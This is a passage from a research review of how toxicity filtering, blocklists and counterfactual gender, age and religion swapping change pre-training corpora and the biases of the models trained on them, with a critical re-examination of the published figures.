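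Quality filters may also reduce coverage of minority language. *SLAyiNG* (2025), which introduces a dataset of queer slang, examined how well a model trained on Dolma predicted sentences containing each slang term. The model did worse on terms whose sentences had low quality scores, but its performance did not vary significantly with toxicity scores. This suggests that quality filters, rather than toxicity classifiers, had removed queer slang from the corpus. This is only a correlation, however. Unusual grammar could both lower a sentence's quality score and make it harder to predict, even if no filter had removed similar sentences.

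### Flagged sentences about transgender people, women and Central Americans

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) extended the work on filters to more groups. It tested four pre-training filters: the blocklist, HateBase, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. It also tested three chatbot guardrails: Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

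The table shows how often five of the seven systems flagged sentences that mentioned each group:

| Group mentioned | Blocklist | Dolma's classifier | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
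| Western Europeans | 46.4% | 29.0% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Central Americans | 99.3% | 8.1% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they are not the rates at which the filters would remove sentences from a whole corpus. The blocklist's 61.4%, for example, is a share of the sentences about women in that set, not of all sentences about women.

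The rates can't show which group loses more text overall. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 sentences about women and 10,000 about men, and the four filters together flag 100 about women and 200 about men. If the blocklist flags 61 of the 100 and 94 of the 200, its rates are 61% for women and 47% for men, close to those in the table. Yet it would remove 0.61% of all sentences about women and 0.94% of those about men. Stranisci and Hardmeier's earlier test did measure removal from whole samples, and it found that the blocklist removed more mentions of women. That test did not cover transgender people or Central Americans.

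The published rates also don't quite fit the description of the set. If every sentence had triggered at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates for each group would add up to at least 100%. For men, they add up to only 77%. Some of the rates may come from other sentences or different thresholds.

The result for Central Americans is so extreme that the sentences themselves need checking. Nearly all of them contained a word from a blocklist of mostly sexual terms, but Dolma's classifier flagged few of them. A large batch of pornographic ads that mention nationalities could produce this pattern. Deleting those ads would be very different from deleting news about Guatemala, although both would lower the region's share of the data.

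Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and weigh the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that the guardrails flagged. For example, they would have kept a sentence about how doctors examine warts, which Dolma's classifier had flagged. Their most common reasons for keeping text were that it contained practical information or a political viewpoint.

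The 88.5% figure is weak evidence about filters in general. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and such sentences are more likely to be borderline. The two students agreed on 85% of their decisions, with a kappa of 0.46. They could also keep a sentence they considered harmful if they thought removing it would be worse. Stranisci and colleagues describe the annotation as a first pass, which they consider sufficient to show that people often disagree with the systems, but not to capture how judgements differ across cultures.

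### Dialects in C4

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) had already found much larger differences for dialects in C4. Google used this dataset, a cleaned version of a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot, to train its T5 model. C4's developers had discarded every document containing a word on the blocklist that Stranisci and Hardmeier later tested. The list was originally meant to keep offensive words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

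Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. They estimated each document's dialect with a statistical model trained on tweets and US census data:

| Most likely dialect | Documents removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other English | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

Only 0.07% of the documents in the finished corpus were in African American English. Working backwards through the share formula gives about 0.11% before the blocklist. The blocklist therefore removed a large part of these documents, but they were already very rare. Other cleaning steps or the choice of web pages could explain their rarity, as could errors by the dialect model, which may work less well on web pages than on tweets.

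A blocklist is especially destructive when it removes whole documents, since one listed word is enough to delete a book chapter. The blocklist cut the corpus by 8% in documents (from 395 to 365 million) but by 21% in tokens (from 198 to 156 billion). The deleted documents therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for those that remained.

Many of the deleted documents were not obscene. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of them into clusters by topic, and only 31% were in largely sexual clusters. Other clusters concerned medicine, science, law and politics. Among the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientations were the most strongly associated with removal. They also read a sample of 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Some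 of these were about same-sex marriage. Most of this small sample was material the blocklist was meant to catch, but Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web corpora.

### Models that handle minority text worse

Two other studies from 2021 examined the effect on the models, using loss or perplexity to measure how well they predict text. Loss increases as the model assigns a lower probability to the words that actually follow. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely options at each step.

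*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of making OpenAI's GPT-2 less toxic after pre-training. One continued the training on non-toxic text. The other three used a toxicity classifier or a second language model to steer or select the output. With PPLM, one of the steering methods, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities.

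Stronger detoxification widened the gap between dialects. GPT-2's perplexity was originally about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. With GeDi, another steering method, the ratio rose to almost 400 at the strongest setting tested. A sensible developer would not release a model that is useless for the dialect, so this figure only shows where the trend leads. Xu and colleagues trace the problem to toxicity data in which annotators had mislabelled text in the dialect and minorities appeared mostly as targets of abuse.

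Welbl and colleagues tested removing toxic documents before training. They scored the documents in C4 for toxicity with Perspective API, then trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the documents that scored below each of three thresholds. The strictest threshold, 0.05, kept 22% of the documents. The resulting model predicted text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data.

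Filtering raised the model's loss more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model had almost the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about actresses (3.414) as on those about male actors (3.412), but after filtering, the loss rose more for actresses. It also rose more for African American English than for white-aligned English. Among ethnic groups, the largest increase was for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Filtering can therefore create a new bias rather than exaggerate an existing one.

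Some of this may be due to the smaller corpus, since deleting 78% of the documents at random would also hurt a model, perhaps most on subjects that were already rare. Welbl and colleagues add that loss can understate bias. A system that generates several answers and discards those a biased classifier flags may almost never mention a group, even though its loss barely changes.

### What filtering achieves

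Filtering toxic text out of the training data makes models less toxic. Welbl and colleagues had each model continue a set of harmless prompts 25 times. The unfiltered model produced at least one continuation that scored as toxic for 44% of the prompts, and the most strictly filtered model did so for 17%. For toxic prompts, the figure fell from 87% to 41%. Perspective API had both filtered the corpus and scored the output, but human raters confirmed the improvement.

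Speakers of African American English may also benefit. When the prompts were tweets in that dialect, the average human toxicity rating of the continuations fell from 0.11 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a fall from 0.10 to 0.04 for white-aligned English. Each average comes from 100 samples and has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.04, so the difference between the two drops may be due to chance. The results suggest that a model can become less fluent in a dialect and still become less abusive towards its speakers.

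The automatic scores understated this success. After strong filtering, Perspective API still rated some continuations as highly toxic, but human raters judged most of these harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5. A developer who tried to remove these remaining outputs would mostly teach the model to avoid harmless mentions of gay people.

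There is also evidence that removing toxic text reduces other biases in a model. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes experiments with small models trained on a corpus in which 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting all of these sentences significantly reduced the models' bias and slightly harmed their performance. Deleting an equal number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance about as much but reduced bias less, so the smaller corpus alone cannot explain the reduction in bias.

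Rewriting a toxic sentence, unlike deleting it, keeps its mention of the group in the corpus, so it should in principle be the better method. The same researchers had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the toxic sentences without changing their meaning, and discarded only the 0.42% it could not detoxify. Performance improved slightly, but bias fell surprisingly little. They suspect that the rewriting added Llama's own style and biases to the corpus.

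### Recognising toxic language

A model trained on little toxic text may also be worse at recognising it, and so less useful for moderating forums or filtering future training corpora.

Longpre and colleagues filtered documents from C4 at five Perspective API toxicity thresholds, trained a model on each version and fine-tuned the models to detect toxic language. The models trained on the most strictly filtered data generated the least toxic text but were the worst at detecting it. An inverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic documents, gave the best detection on every dataset they tried. Welbl and colleagues found a similar but modest drop in detection, from an F1 score of 0.78 for a toxicity classifier built on their unfiltered model to 0.73 for one built on their most strictly filtered model.

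Toxicity filtering also affected tasks unrelated to toxicity. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering at a threshold of 0.5 removed 24% of C4 and lowered average question-answering performance by 2.0%. They suggest that the loss of training data may be the reason. But a quality filter that removed 27% of the corpus raised performance by 1.2%, so the effect depends on which documents a filter removes as well as how many.

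These losses may not conflict with the better test results that Dolma's developers got from stricter filtering, because Dolma's filter removed individual sentences, while Longpre and colleagues removed whole documents. If a long article quotes an insult, removing only that sentence can leave the rest of the article useful.

Choosing sources by their toxicity involves the same trade-off between reducing toxic generation and preserving toxicity detection. When Longpre and colleagues left books out of another corpus, the Pile, toxic generation fell by 6.2%, but toxicity detection also fell by 1.3%. Leaving out Wikipedia, which makes up only about 2% of the data, raised toxic generation by 4.2%. They recommend choosing a filter based on what the model is for.

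### Keeping some toxic text on purpose

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that developers should consider leaving some toxic text in the pre-training data. Most people use models that have had further training or other corrections, so Li and colleagues judge the data by how toxic the model is after those corrections.

Their argument depends on how a model stores concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of concept i by its largest overlap with any other concept:

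Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, for all j ≠ i

Each v is a vector of length 1 that points in a concept's direction. An entanglement of 0 means the concept has its own direction, and 1 means it shares a direction with another concept. If toxicity overlaps with medical vocabulary, for example, suppressing one also damages the other. In a tiny artificial model, Li and colleagues found that adding examples of a rare concept made it less entangled.

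To test the idea on language, they trained models with about a billion parameters on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 text constant so that adding toxic text didn't reduce the amount of clean text. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts some of a model's internal activations away from the toxic direction while it writes. Another was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

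The table shows average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts:

| Correction after pre-training | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean data | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
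| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |

The model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained on clean data before any correction, but less toxic after every correction in the table. The difference was large for DPO and for steering on ToxiGen, but small for ordinary fine-tuning. Weak steering barely affected the models' ability to predict ordinary text. Strong steering reduced toxicity much further, to 2.6 on ToxiGen for the 4chan model, but raised that model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23.

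With steering, training data with about 10% 4chan text worked best, and larger amounts made the steered models more toxic again. Li and colleagues warn that developers would have to find the right amount for their own models by experiment. They also tested whether the 4chan model was harder to trick into harmful answers. With strong steering, attacks on it succeeded for 38.5% of 200 prompts, compared with 46% for the clean model, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

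These results give good reason not to assume that the cleanest corpus produces the least toxic model, but they don't establish how toxic text affects other biases. Li and colleagues scored the outputs with Perspective API, which misses politely worded stereotypes. Adding abusive posts could also make a count of identity terms look more balanced, because the posts mention the minorities being attacked. The benefit also depends on applying the correction, because without it the model pre-trained on more toxic text is more toxic than the one pre-trained on cleaner text.

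## How balancing groups affects stereotypes

Filtering unintentionally changes a group's share of a corpus. Developers can also change it on purpose by adding text about a rare group, discarding text about a common one, or editing sentences so that they refer to a different group. Editing is convenient because it needs no new text, only a list of word pairs such as "he" and "she". However, editing can make two groups equally common without changing a stereotype about one of them.

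### Counterfactual data augmentation

The standard editing method is counterfactual data augmentation, which Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, introduced. A program searches each sentence for words on a list of gendered pairs, replaces each one with its partner, and adds the new sentence to the corpus. "He is a software developer" stays, and "She is a software developer" joins it. In a labelled dataset D, the copy keeps the label of the original, so the new dataset is

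D ∪ {(c(x), y) for every (x, y) in D}

where x is a text, y is its label and c is the swap. Every text now has a twin that differs only in gender and has the same label, so a model gains nothing by taking gender into account.

A program that swaps gendered words has to know which "her" is possessive, because "Her teacher was proud of her" should become "His teacher was proud of him". Lu and colleagues also leave a gendered word unchanged when it refers to a named person, to avoid sentences about a king called Elizabeth. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) points out that swapping is harder in inflected languages because other words have to change too. In the Spanish sentence "La enfermera está cansada" ("The nurse is tired"), a swap changes three of the four words.

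Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, distinguish two forms of the method. The two-sided form, which Lu and colleagues used, keeps both the original sentence and the swapped one. The one-sided form replaces the original with the swapped sentence. Görge and colleagues chose the one-sided form to avoid doubling the size of the corpus. They also swap only from the more common group to a rarer one.

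Doubling a corpus makes its word counts unnatural, because almost every word then occurs an even number of times and hardly any word occurs exactly once. In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) avoid this by giving each document a 50% chance of having "he" and "she" swapped. The swapped version replaces the original, so the corpus stays the same size.

### Equal counts in the corpus of nurses and engineers

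In the invented corpus of 100 sentences, 18 of the 20 nurses and 8 of the 80 engineers are women. With 26 women and 74 men, its demographic representation score is 0.24. Someone who wants equal numbers could turn 24 of the sentences about male engineers into sentences about female engineers. The table compares the result with two-sided swapping of the whole corpus:

| | Original | 24 engineers swapped | Two-sided swapping |
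|---|---|---|---|
| Women among nurses | 18 of 20 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Women among engineers | 8 of 80 (10%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| Women in the corpus | 26% | 50% | 50% |
| Representation score | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| PMI of "female" and "nurse" | 1.79 | 0.85 | 0 |
| PMI of "female" and "engineer" | −1.38 | −0.32 | 0 |

The 24 swaps remove all the representation bias but don't touch a single sentence about a nurse. A model that learns which pronoun follows "nurse" would see "she" as often as before. Pointwise mutual information nevertheless falls by half, because it compares the share of women among nurses with their share of the whole corpus:

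before: log₂(0.90 / 0.26) = 1.79

after: log₂(0.90 / 0.50) = 0.85

Only the second number in the brackets has changed. Other measures change by different amounts. Women were originally 25.6 times as likely as men to be nurses, and are now 9 times as likely (36% against 4%). The odds ratio falls from 81 to 13.5. So for the same edit, a researcher could report that the link between women and nursing shrank by 0%, 53%, 65% or 83%, depending on the measure.

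The larger reductions are correct, since female engineers are more common now, but they combine a stereotype that changed with one that didn't. Reporting the share of women separately for each job shows which one changed.

Two-sided swapping removes both associations but adds 100 invented sentences. It also removes any accurate information in the original proportions. If 90% of a country's nurses are women, the new corpus no longer reflects that, which the developer may or may not want.

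One-sided swapping from men to women can strengthen a stereotype. Suppose a program swaps each male sentence with a probability of 50%. On average, it changes 36 of the 72 male engineers and one of the two male nurses. Women are then 55% of the engineers, but their share of the nurses rises from 90% to 95%, and the corpus is 63% female. The program adds no male nurses because it never turns a woman into a man.

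The direction of the swaps therefore matters as much as their number. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) used swapping to build two opposite datasets from Wikipedia sentences. For the stereotypical dataset, the researchers kept sentences that followed a stereotype and swapped those that didn't. They did the reverse for the anti-stereotypical one. In the invented corpus, the first procedure gives 20 female nurses and 80 male engineers, and the second gives 20 male nurses and 80 female engineers. Both have a representation score of 0.30.

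### Skew and stereotype in models

Manela and colleagues make the same distinction when testing models in *Stereotype and Skew* (2021). They use WinoBias, a set of sentences about jobs in which a model has to match a pronoun to a person. Some sentences follow gender stereotypes and others go against them. The paper defines skew as the average gap between a model's scores for male and female pronouns, and stereotype as the average gap between its scores for the two kinds of sentence.

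A model that always chose "he" would have a large skew but a stereotype of zero, because it would do equally well on male engineers and male nurses. Choosing "he" for every engineer and "she" for every nurse would instead produce no skew and the highest possible stereotype. Manela and colleagues found that, among models that had not been fine-tuned, those with more of one bias tended to have less of the other, and they suggest a trade-off. This may be partly arithmetic, since a model that nearly always answers "he" can't vary its answer by job.

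They also fine-tuned BERT, an older Google language model, on a dataset they had balanced by gender. This reduced both skew and stereotype compared with fine-tuning on the unbalanced data.

*The SAME score* (2022), which proposes bias measures for word vectors, proves that one of its measures responds to skew but not to stereotypes, and that another does the reverse, so a single measure of "gender bias" can easily miss one of them. It also reports experiments that trained BERT on many artificial datasets, varying the overall gender balance and the balance within each occupation separately.

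Language models can write about women more often than men and still follow stereotypes about which jobs each does. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for the opening of a story about a person in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. Women were at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, and men in only 5. But the order of the occupations, from most male to most female, followed human stereotypes. Its correlation with people's ratings of the jobs was between 0.46 and 0.74, depending on the model. For every model, this was higher than the correlation with the actual gender makeup of the American workforce. Both findings can be true because a correlation between rankings doesn't change if every occupation becomes more female by the same amount.

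Chen and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful and harmless caused the surplus of women, because the older GPT-2 XL, which had no such training, wrote about men 82% of the time. That is plausible, but GPT-2 XL also differs from the newer models in size and training data. Current models also differ from one another in the direction of their bias. In one experiment in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026), two of ten models attributed stereotypically masculine phrases to women more often than they attributed stereotypically feminine phrases to men, and three did the opposite.

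### Gender beyond the word list

Two-sided swapping works perfectly on the invented corpus because every sentence in it marks gender with a word on the list. Real text also marks gender with first names. Lu and colleagues add to the problem by not swapping gendered words that refer to a named person. Hall Maudslay and colleagues give the example of a passage about a powerful executive called Tom. The program doesn't swap "he" because it refers to Tom, so the doubled corpus contains the passage twice and no version about a woman.

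Hall Maudslay and colleagues argue that this strengthens the association between men and executives. Doubling every such passage doesn't change the share of men among executives, but the rest of the corpus becomes more balanced, so the association stands out more.

To solve this, they swap first names as well. They took the 2,500 most common names of each gender from American birth records and paired names that were similar in frequency and in how strongly they indicated gender. Both criteria are necessary. If "John" became "Taylor", which is common for both genders, readers might still take the person for a man. If "James" became the much rarer "Sybil", "Sybil" would occur mostly in passages originally about men and so become a new sign of male contexts.

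They then trained word vectors on each version of two corpora, the news collection Gigaword and Wikipedia, and ran the Word Embedding Association Test. The effect sizes below show how much more closely the vectors link mathematics or science with men, and the arts with women:

| Two-sided swapping | Gigaword, mathematics | Gigaword, science | Wikipedia, mathematics | Wikipedia, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
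| None | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| All listed words | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| Listed words, except for named people | 1.16 | 1.46 | 1.52 | 1.57 |
| Listed words and first names | −0.49 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 1.54 |

On Gigaword, the exception for named people removed most of the benefit, while swapping names increased it greatly. On Wikipedia, hardly anything reduced the gender stereotype about science. This may be because the effect size does not depend on how large the differences between vectors are, so it can stay high after swapping has made them small. Swapping names also made the words with the strongest gender bias cluster less by gender. Gonen and Goldberg had found this hidden bias in word vectors after others had removed the gender direction.

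### Basic and checked swapping in Small Heap

Görge and colleagues tested one-sided swapping on gender, age and religion. Their program counts the identity terms, removes sentences with strong stereotypes, and then swaps terms in the remaining sentences. It filters before swapping so that it doesn't copy a stereotype onto another group. The filter removed 2.6% of the sentences that mentioned gender, 3.4% of those that mentioned age and 7.8% of those that mentioned religion, so a religious group's terms can decline noticeably before balancing begins.

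In the basic version, the program has a 50% chance of replacing a term that refers to the majority group. It picks the new word from the minority groups' lists and checks only the grammar, to get pronouns right.

The checked version skips any sentence that contains a year or one of 34 political and historical terms, such as "president", "war" or "died". It calculates how many sentences need to change, instead of tossing a coin for each one. A language model chooses the new word in 80% of cases, and the program picks one at random in the rest. The program then discards the new sentence unless the model judges it to be grammatical and factually correct.

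| Attribute | Version | Sentences changed | Representation score | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Basic | 189,667 (38%) | 0.216 → 0.121 | 40% |
| Gender | Checked | 80,279 (16%) | 0.216 → 0.080 | 77% |
| Age | Basic | 18,056 (34%) | 0.355 → 0.054 | 23% |
| Age | Checked | 1,306 (2%) | 0.355 → 0.334 | 78% |
| Religion | Basic | 6,124 (30%) | 0.409 → 0.217 | 6% |
| Religion | Checked | 1,216 (6%) | 0.409 → 0.378 | 46% |

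For gender, the checked version was better on both measures. For age and religion, it also made fewer mistakes than the basic version, but it altered so few sentences that the scores barely changed.

For the last column, one person judged 100 sentences per version. A decision also counted as correct if the program rightly left a sentence alone. For age, the program swapped only 2% of the sentences available to it, so the 78% figure doesn't measure how many of the swapped sentences were good. The checked version's correctness was only 46% for religion, although Görge and colleagues write that it exceeds 70%.

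Terms for religion and age are hard to swap because writers seldom mention either without a reason. English grammar makes people write "he" or "she" even when gender is irrelevant, so "The engineer said she would review the code" works just as well with "he". But writers usually call a school Catholic because its religion matters to the story, and changing the word then makes the rest of the sentence false or absurd.

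### From too many men to too many women

The representation score doesn't show which group is in the majority, so a score of 0.121 could mean that 62.1% of the gendered terms are male or that 62.1% are female. Small Heap began with 592,243 male terms out of 827,704. Basic swapping changed 189,667 sentences, each of which lost at least one male term, so at most 402,576 male terms were left, or 48.6% of the total. The stereotype filter also removed some terms, but far too few to bring the male share back to 62%, so the score must mean that about 62% of the terms were now female.

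The apparent 44% reduction in bias was a swing from 72% male terms to 62% female terms. This happened because each male term had a 50% probability of being swapped, which cuts the male share in half, from 71.6% to about 36%. That probability would balance only a corpus with no female terms, whereas balancing Small Heap required swapping 30% of its male terms.

Luck explains much of the impressive result for age. Terms for young people made up 69% of the total, and halving that gives 34%, almost exactly the one-third share that each of three groups would have in an equal split. For religion, halving the Christian terms and dividing the rest evenly among the other four religions gives a score of 0.21, close to the reported 0.217. Hindu and Buddhist terms would still make up only about 10% each.

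The checked version probably left a male majority. Its score of 0.080 means that the larger group has 58% of the terms. The program would have had to change about 1.4 terms per sentence to leave a male majority, close to the basic version's 1.5, but three per sentence to leave a female one.

The checked version can also leave groups unbalanced when there are more than two, because it divides the majority group's surplus evenly among the others, regardless of their current shares. For religion, even if every swap passed the checks, Islam would rise from 20% to 30% of the terms and Buddhism only to 12%, giving a score of 0.16 rather than zero.

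Skipping political and historical sentences creates another imbalance. Suppose that 90% of the gendered terms near "president" are male. The program leaves these sentences unchanged while the male share of the whole corpus falls from 72% to 58%, so the mutual information between "male" and "president" rises from 0.33 to 0.63. Görge and colleagues measured only the counts of each group. They expect swapping, particularly in its two-sided form, to weaken implicit stereotypes and embedding bias as well, but leave that to further research.

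### Invented facts

Swapping can also put false information into a corpus. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example of a sentence about a woman's hot flashes during menopause, which becomes nonsense when "she" is changed to "he". Readers will notice an error like this, but more plausible errors are harder to spot.

Görge and colleagues list several examples from Small Heap that got past the checks. An investor who wanted to split California into six states became a woman, the Lutheran Federal Credit Union became Jewish, and a complaint that a piece of technology was spoiling "our children" became one about millennials. These examples understate the benefit of checking, because Görge and colleagues deliberately chose sentences that both versions had changed, and the main strength of the checked version is that it often leaves sentences unchanged.

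The most troubling example is a news report about a teacher who, according to supporters, lost her job at a Catholic school after naming her female partner in an obituary. In the checked version, the school is Hindu. The swap improves the representation score by adding a mention of Hinduism, but the mention is a false accusation. If many of the Christian sentences in a corpus report misconduct, swapping will attribute that misconduct evenly to religions that had nothing to do with it, and a count of identity terms will not detect the harm.

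A language model can't catch such errors from the sentence alone. Nothing in the report indicates the school's religion, so the Hindu version looks as correct as the Catholic one. The instructions also set a low standard, because one of the examples meant to teach the model to choose natural replacements turns a Buddhist monk into a "Jewish monk".

Parihar and colleagues swap the gendered words in each sentence, then have Llama 3 8B rephrase it with more context so that it reads more like ordinary text. The smaller model they want to improve also processes several rephrasings of each sentence, which they group by meaning. If the model's probability is spread over many meanings, the sentence is ambiguous or confusing to it. They discard the most uncertain sentences, for example the top 30%.

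They report less bias than with ordinary swapping and better language skills in the trained models. But the filter tests whether a small model rates a sentence as clear, not whether the sentence is true, and asking a language model for more context increases the risk that it will make things up. Such errors may be tolerable in a small corpus meant only to change how a model treats gender, but the method is a poor way to edit news or encyclopedia text from which a model is supposed to learn facts.

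### Gender-neutral rewriting

Another option is to remove irrelevant references to gender. Bartl and Leavy (2024), in *From 'Showgirls' to 'Performers'*, searched 200 million tokens of web text for words with a gendered beginning or ending, such as "spokesman" and "showgirl". "Spokesman" occurred 44,004 times and "spokeswoman" 14,044 times. Their final list pairs 692 such words with neutral ones, so "policeman" becomes "police officer". They then used an existing program to replace "he" and "she" with singular "they".

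Görge and colleagues compared Small Heap, which comes from this project, with its neutral version. The representation score fell from 0.216 in the original to 0.145 in the neutral version, so about 64% of the remaining gendered terms were still male. Bartl and Leavy tested three small models and got mixed results, which varied by model and measure.

Neutral rewriting doesn't give anyone the wrong gender, though it can lose other information. In one of Bartl and Leavy's examples, "He told newsmen at the scene" becomes "They told reporters at the scene", which leaves unclear whether one person or several spoke. Except in names, the program also replaces listed words without considering context, which can make sentences ungrammatical.

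In the corpus of nurses and engineers, replacing every gendered pronoun with a neutral one would remove both stereotypes without adding fictional male nurses. It would also hide the fact that eight of the engineers were women, so a model trained on the corpus would have no examples of female engineers.

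## Whether less biased data produces a less biased model

Developers reduce bias in a corpus in the hope of reducing it in models trained on that corpus. Because pre-training is expensive, most researchers test whether this works by fine-tuning a pre-trained model on corrected text and comparing its bias before and after. But fine-tuning on any text changes a model, so a difference in bias may not come from the corrections.

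### The same models trained three ways

Görge and colleagues added a control to separate the two effects. They used three already trained models: Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They tested each one without changes, after fine-tuning on original Small Heap sentences that mention gender, and after fine-tuning on a similar amount of debiased text, in which they had removed strong stereotypes and swapped some male terms for female ones. They fine-tuned separate models for the basic and checked versions of swapping. All the fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's existing parameters unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones.

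These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Unbiased score | Untouched | Original text | Basic swapping | Checked swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditBias | 0 | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.41 | −1.55 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.5 | 0.641 | 0.603 | 0.631 | 0.625 |
| BBQ | 0 | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| HONEST | 0 | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.121 |

RedditBias tests whether a model rates biased sentences as more likely for one gender than for the other. CrowS-Pairs counts how often a model rates a stereotypical sentence as more likely than a nearly identical one. BBQ uses questions that can't be answered from the information given and checks whether the model's answers follow stereotypes. HONEST checks for hurtful sentence completions.

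Both debiased models scored better than the untouched model on all four tests, but the model fine-tuned on the original, biased text scored better than either of them on three of the four. Görge and colleagues point out that many earlier studies compared their debiased models only with untouched ones, and so may have attributed an effect of fine-tuning to the debiased data.

These results don't show that the debiased data did harm, either. RedditBias scores are t-values, and values between about −2 and 2 could easily be due to chance. The untouched model is therefore clearly biased by this test, but the three tuned ones can't be ranked. The CrowS-Pairs scores are consistent with a set of 320 pairs, so the gap between the original text and checked swapping would be seven pairs. The smaller models gave mixed results too. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the original text did better on RedditBias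 and HONEST, and the debiased text did better on CrowS-Pairs and BBQ.

Some of the reduction in bias from ordinary fine-tuning may occur because the model becomes worse at predicting text in general, including stereotypes. The larger Llama's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, fell from 60.0% to 53.6% after fine-tuning on the original text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* also reports a correlation of 0.75 between language ability and bias scores across 16 standard models.

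### Nurses and engineers in the tuned models

Görge and colleagues also designed a simpler test, in which each model completes 20 openings such as "The nurse is a" 100 times. Ten of the jobs are stereotypically female and ten stereotypically male, and each set gets its own demographic representation score. With two genders, this score is the distance from an even split, so it converts directly into the female share of the gendered words. The last column gives the difference between the two sets of jobs, calculated before rounding:

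| Model | Version | Female share, "female" jobs | Female share, "male" jobs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | Untouched | 71% | 21% | 50 points |
| | Original text | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| | Basic swapping | 85% | 64% | 21 points |
| | Checked swapping | 74% | 47% | 27 points |
| Llama, 1 billion | Untouched | 73% | 25% | 48 points |
| | Original text | 72% | 19% | 53 points |
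| | Basic swapping | 88% | 59% | 29 points |
| | Checked swapping | 87% | 51% | 36 points |
| Qwen, 0.6 billion | Untouched | 78% | 36% | 42 points |
| | Original text | 85% | 29% | 55 points |
| | Basic swapping | 98% | 84% | 14 points |
| | Checked swapping | 95% | 65% | 30 points |

For the largest model, checked swapping lowered the score for stereotypically male jobs from 0.29 to 0.03, which is almost balanced. The score for stereotypically female jobs rose from 0.21 in the untouched model to 0.24, which Görge and colleagues call a minimal overcorrection. That rise is small, but 0.24 is more than double the 0.10 scored by the model tuned on the original text.

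The swapped data affected both skew and stereotype. It made every model write about women more often, whatever the job. The difference between the two sets of jobs, which is the better measure of the stereotype, was also smaller in every debiased model than in the corresponding model tuned on the original text. So the debiased data weakened the stereotype, though the figures for Qwen with basic swapping exaggerate this, since a model that nearly always writes about women has little room to vary by job.

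One-sided swapping explains the pattern well. It added examples of female engineers but none of male nurses, so the new examples the models saw contradicted only one half of the stereotype. Basic swapping had left a majority of female terms in the corpus and shifted the models the most.

Checked swapping probably left a male majority in the text, but the 8-billion-parameter model tuned on that text used female words about 61% of the time across all 20 jobs. This may be because the program skipped political and historical sentences, which concentrated the swaps in everyday sentences like those in the test.

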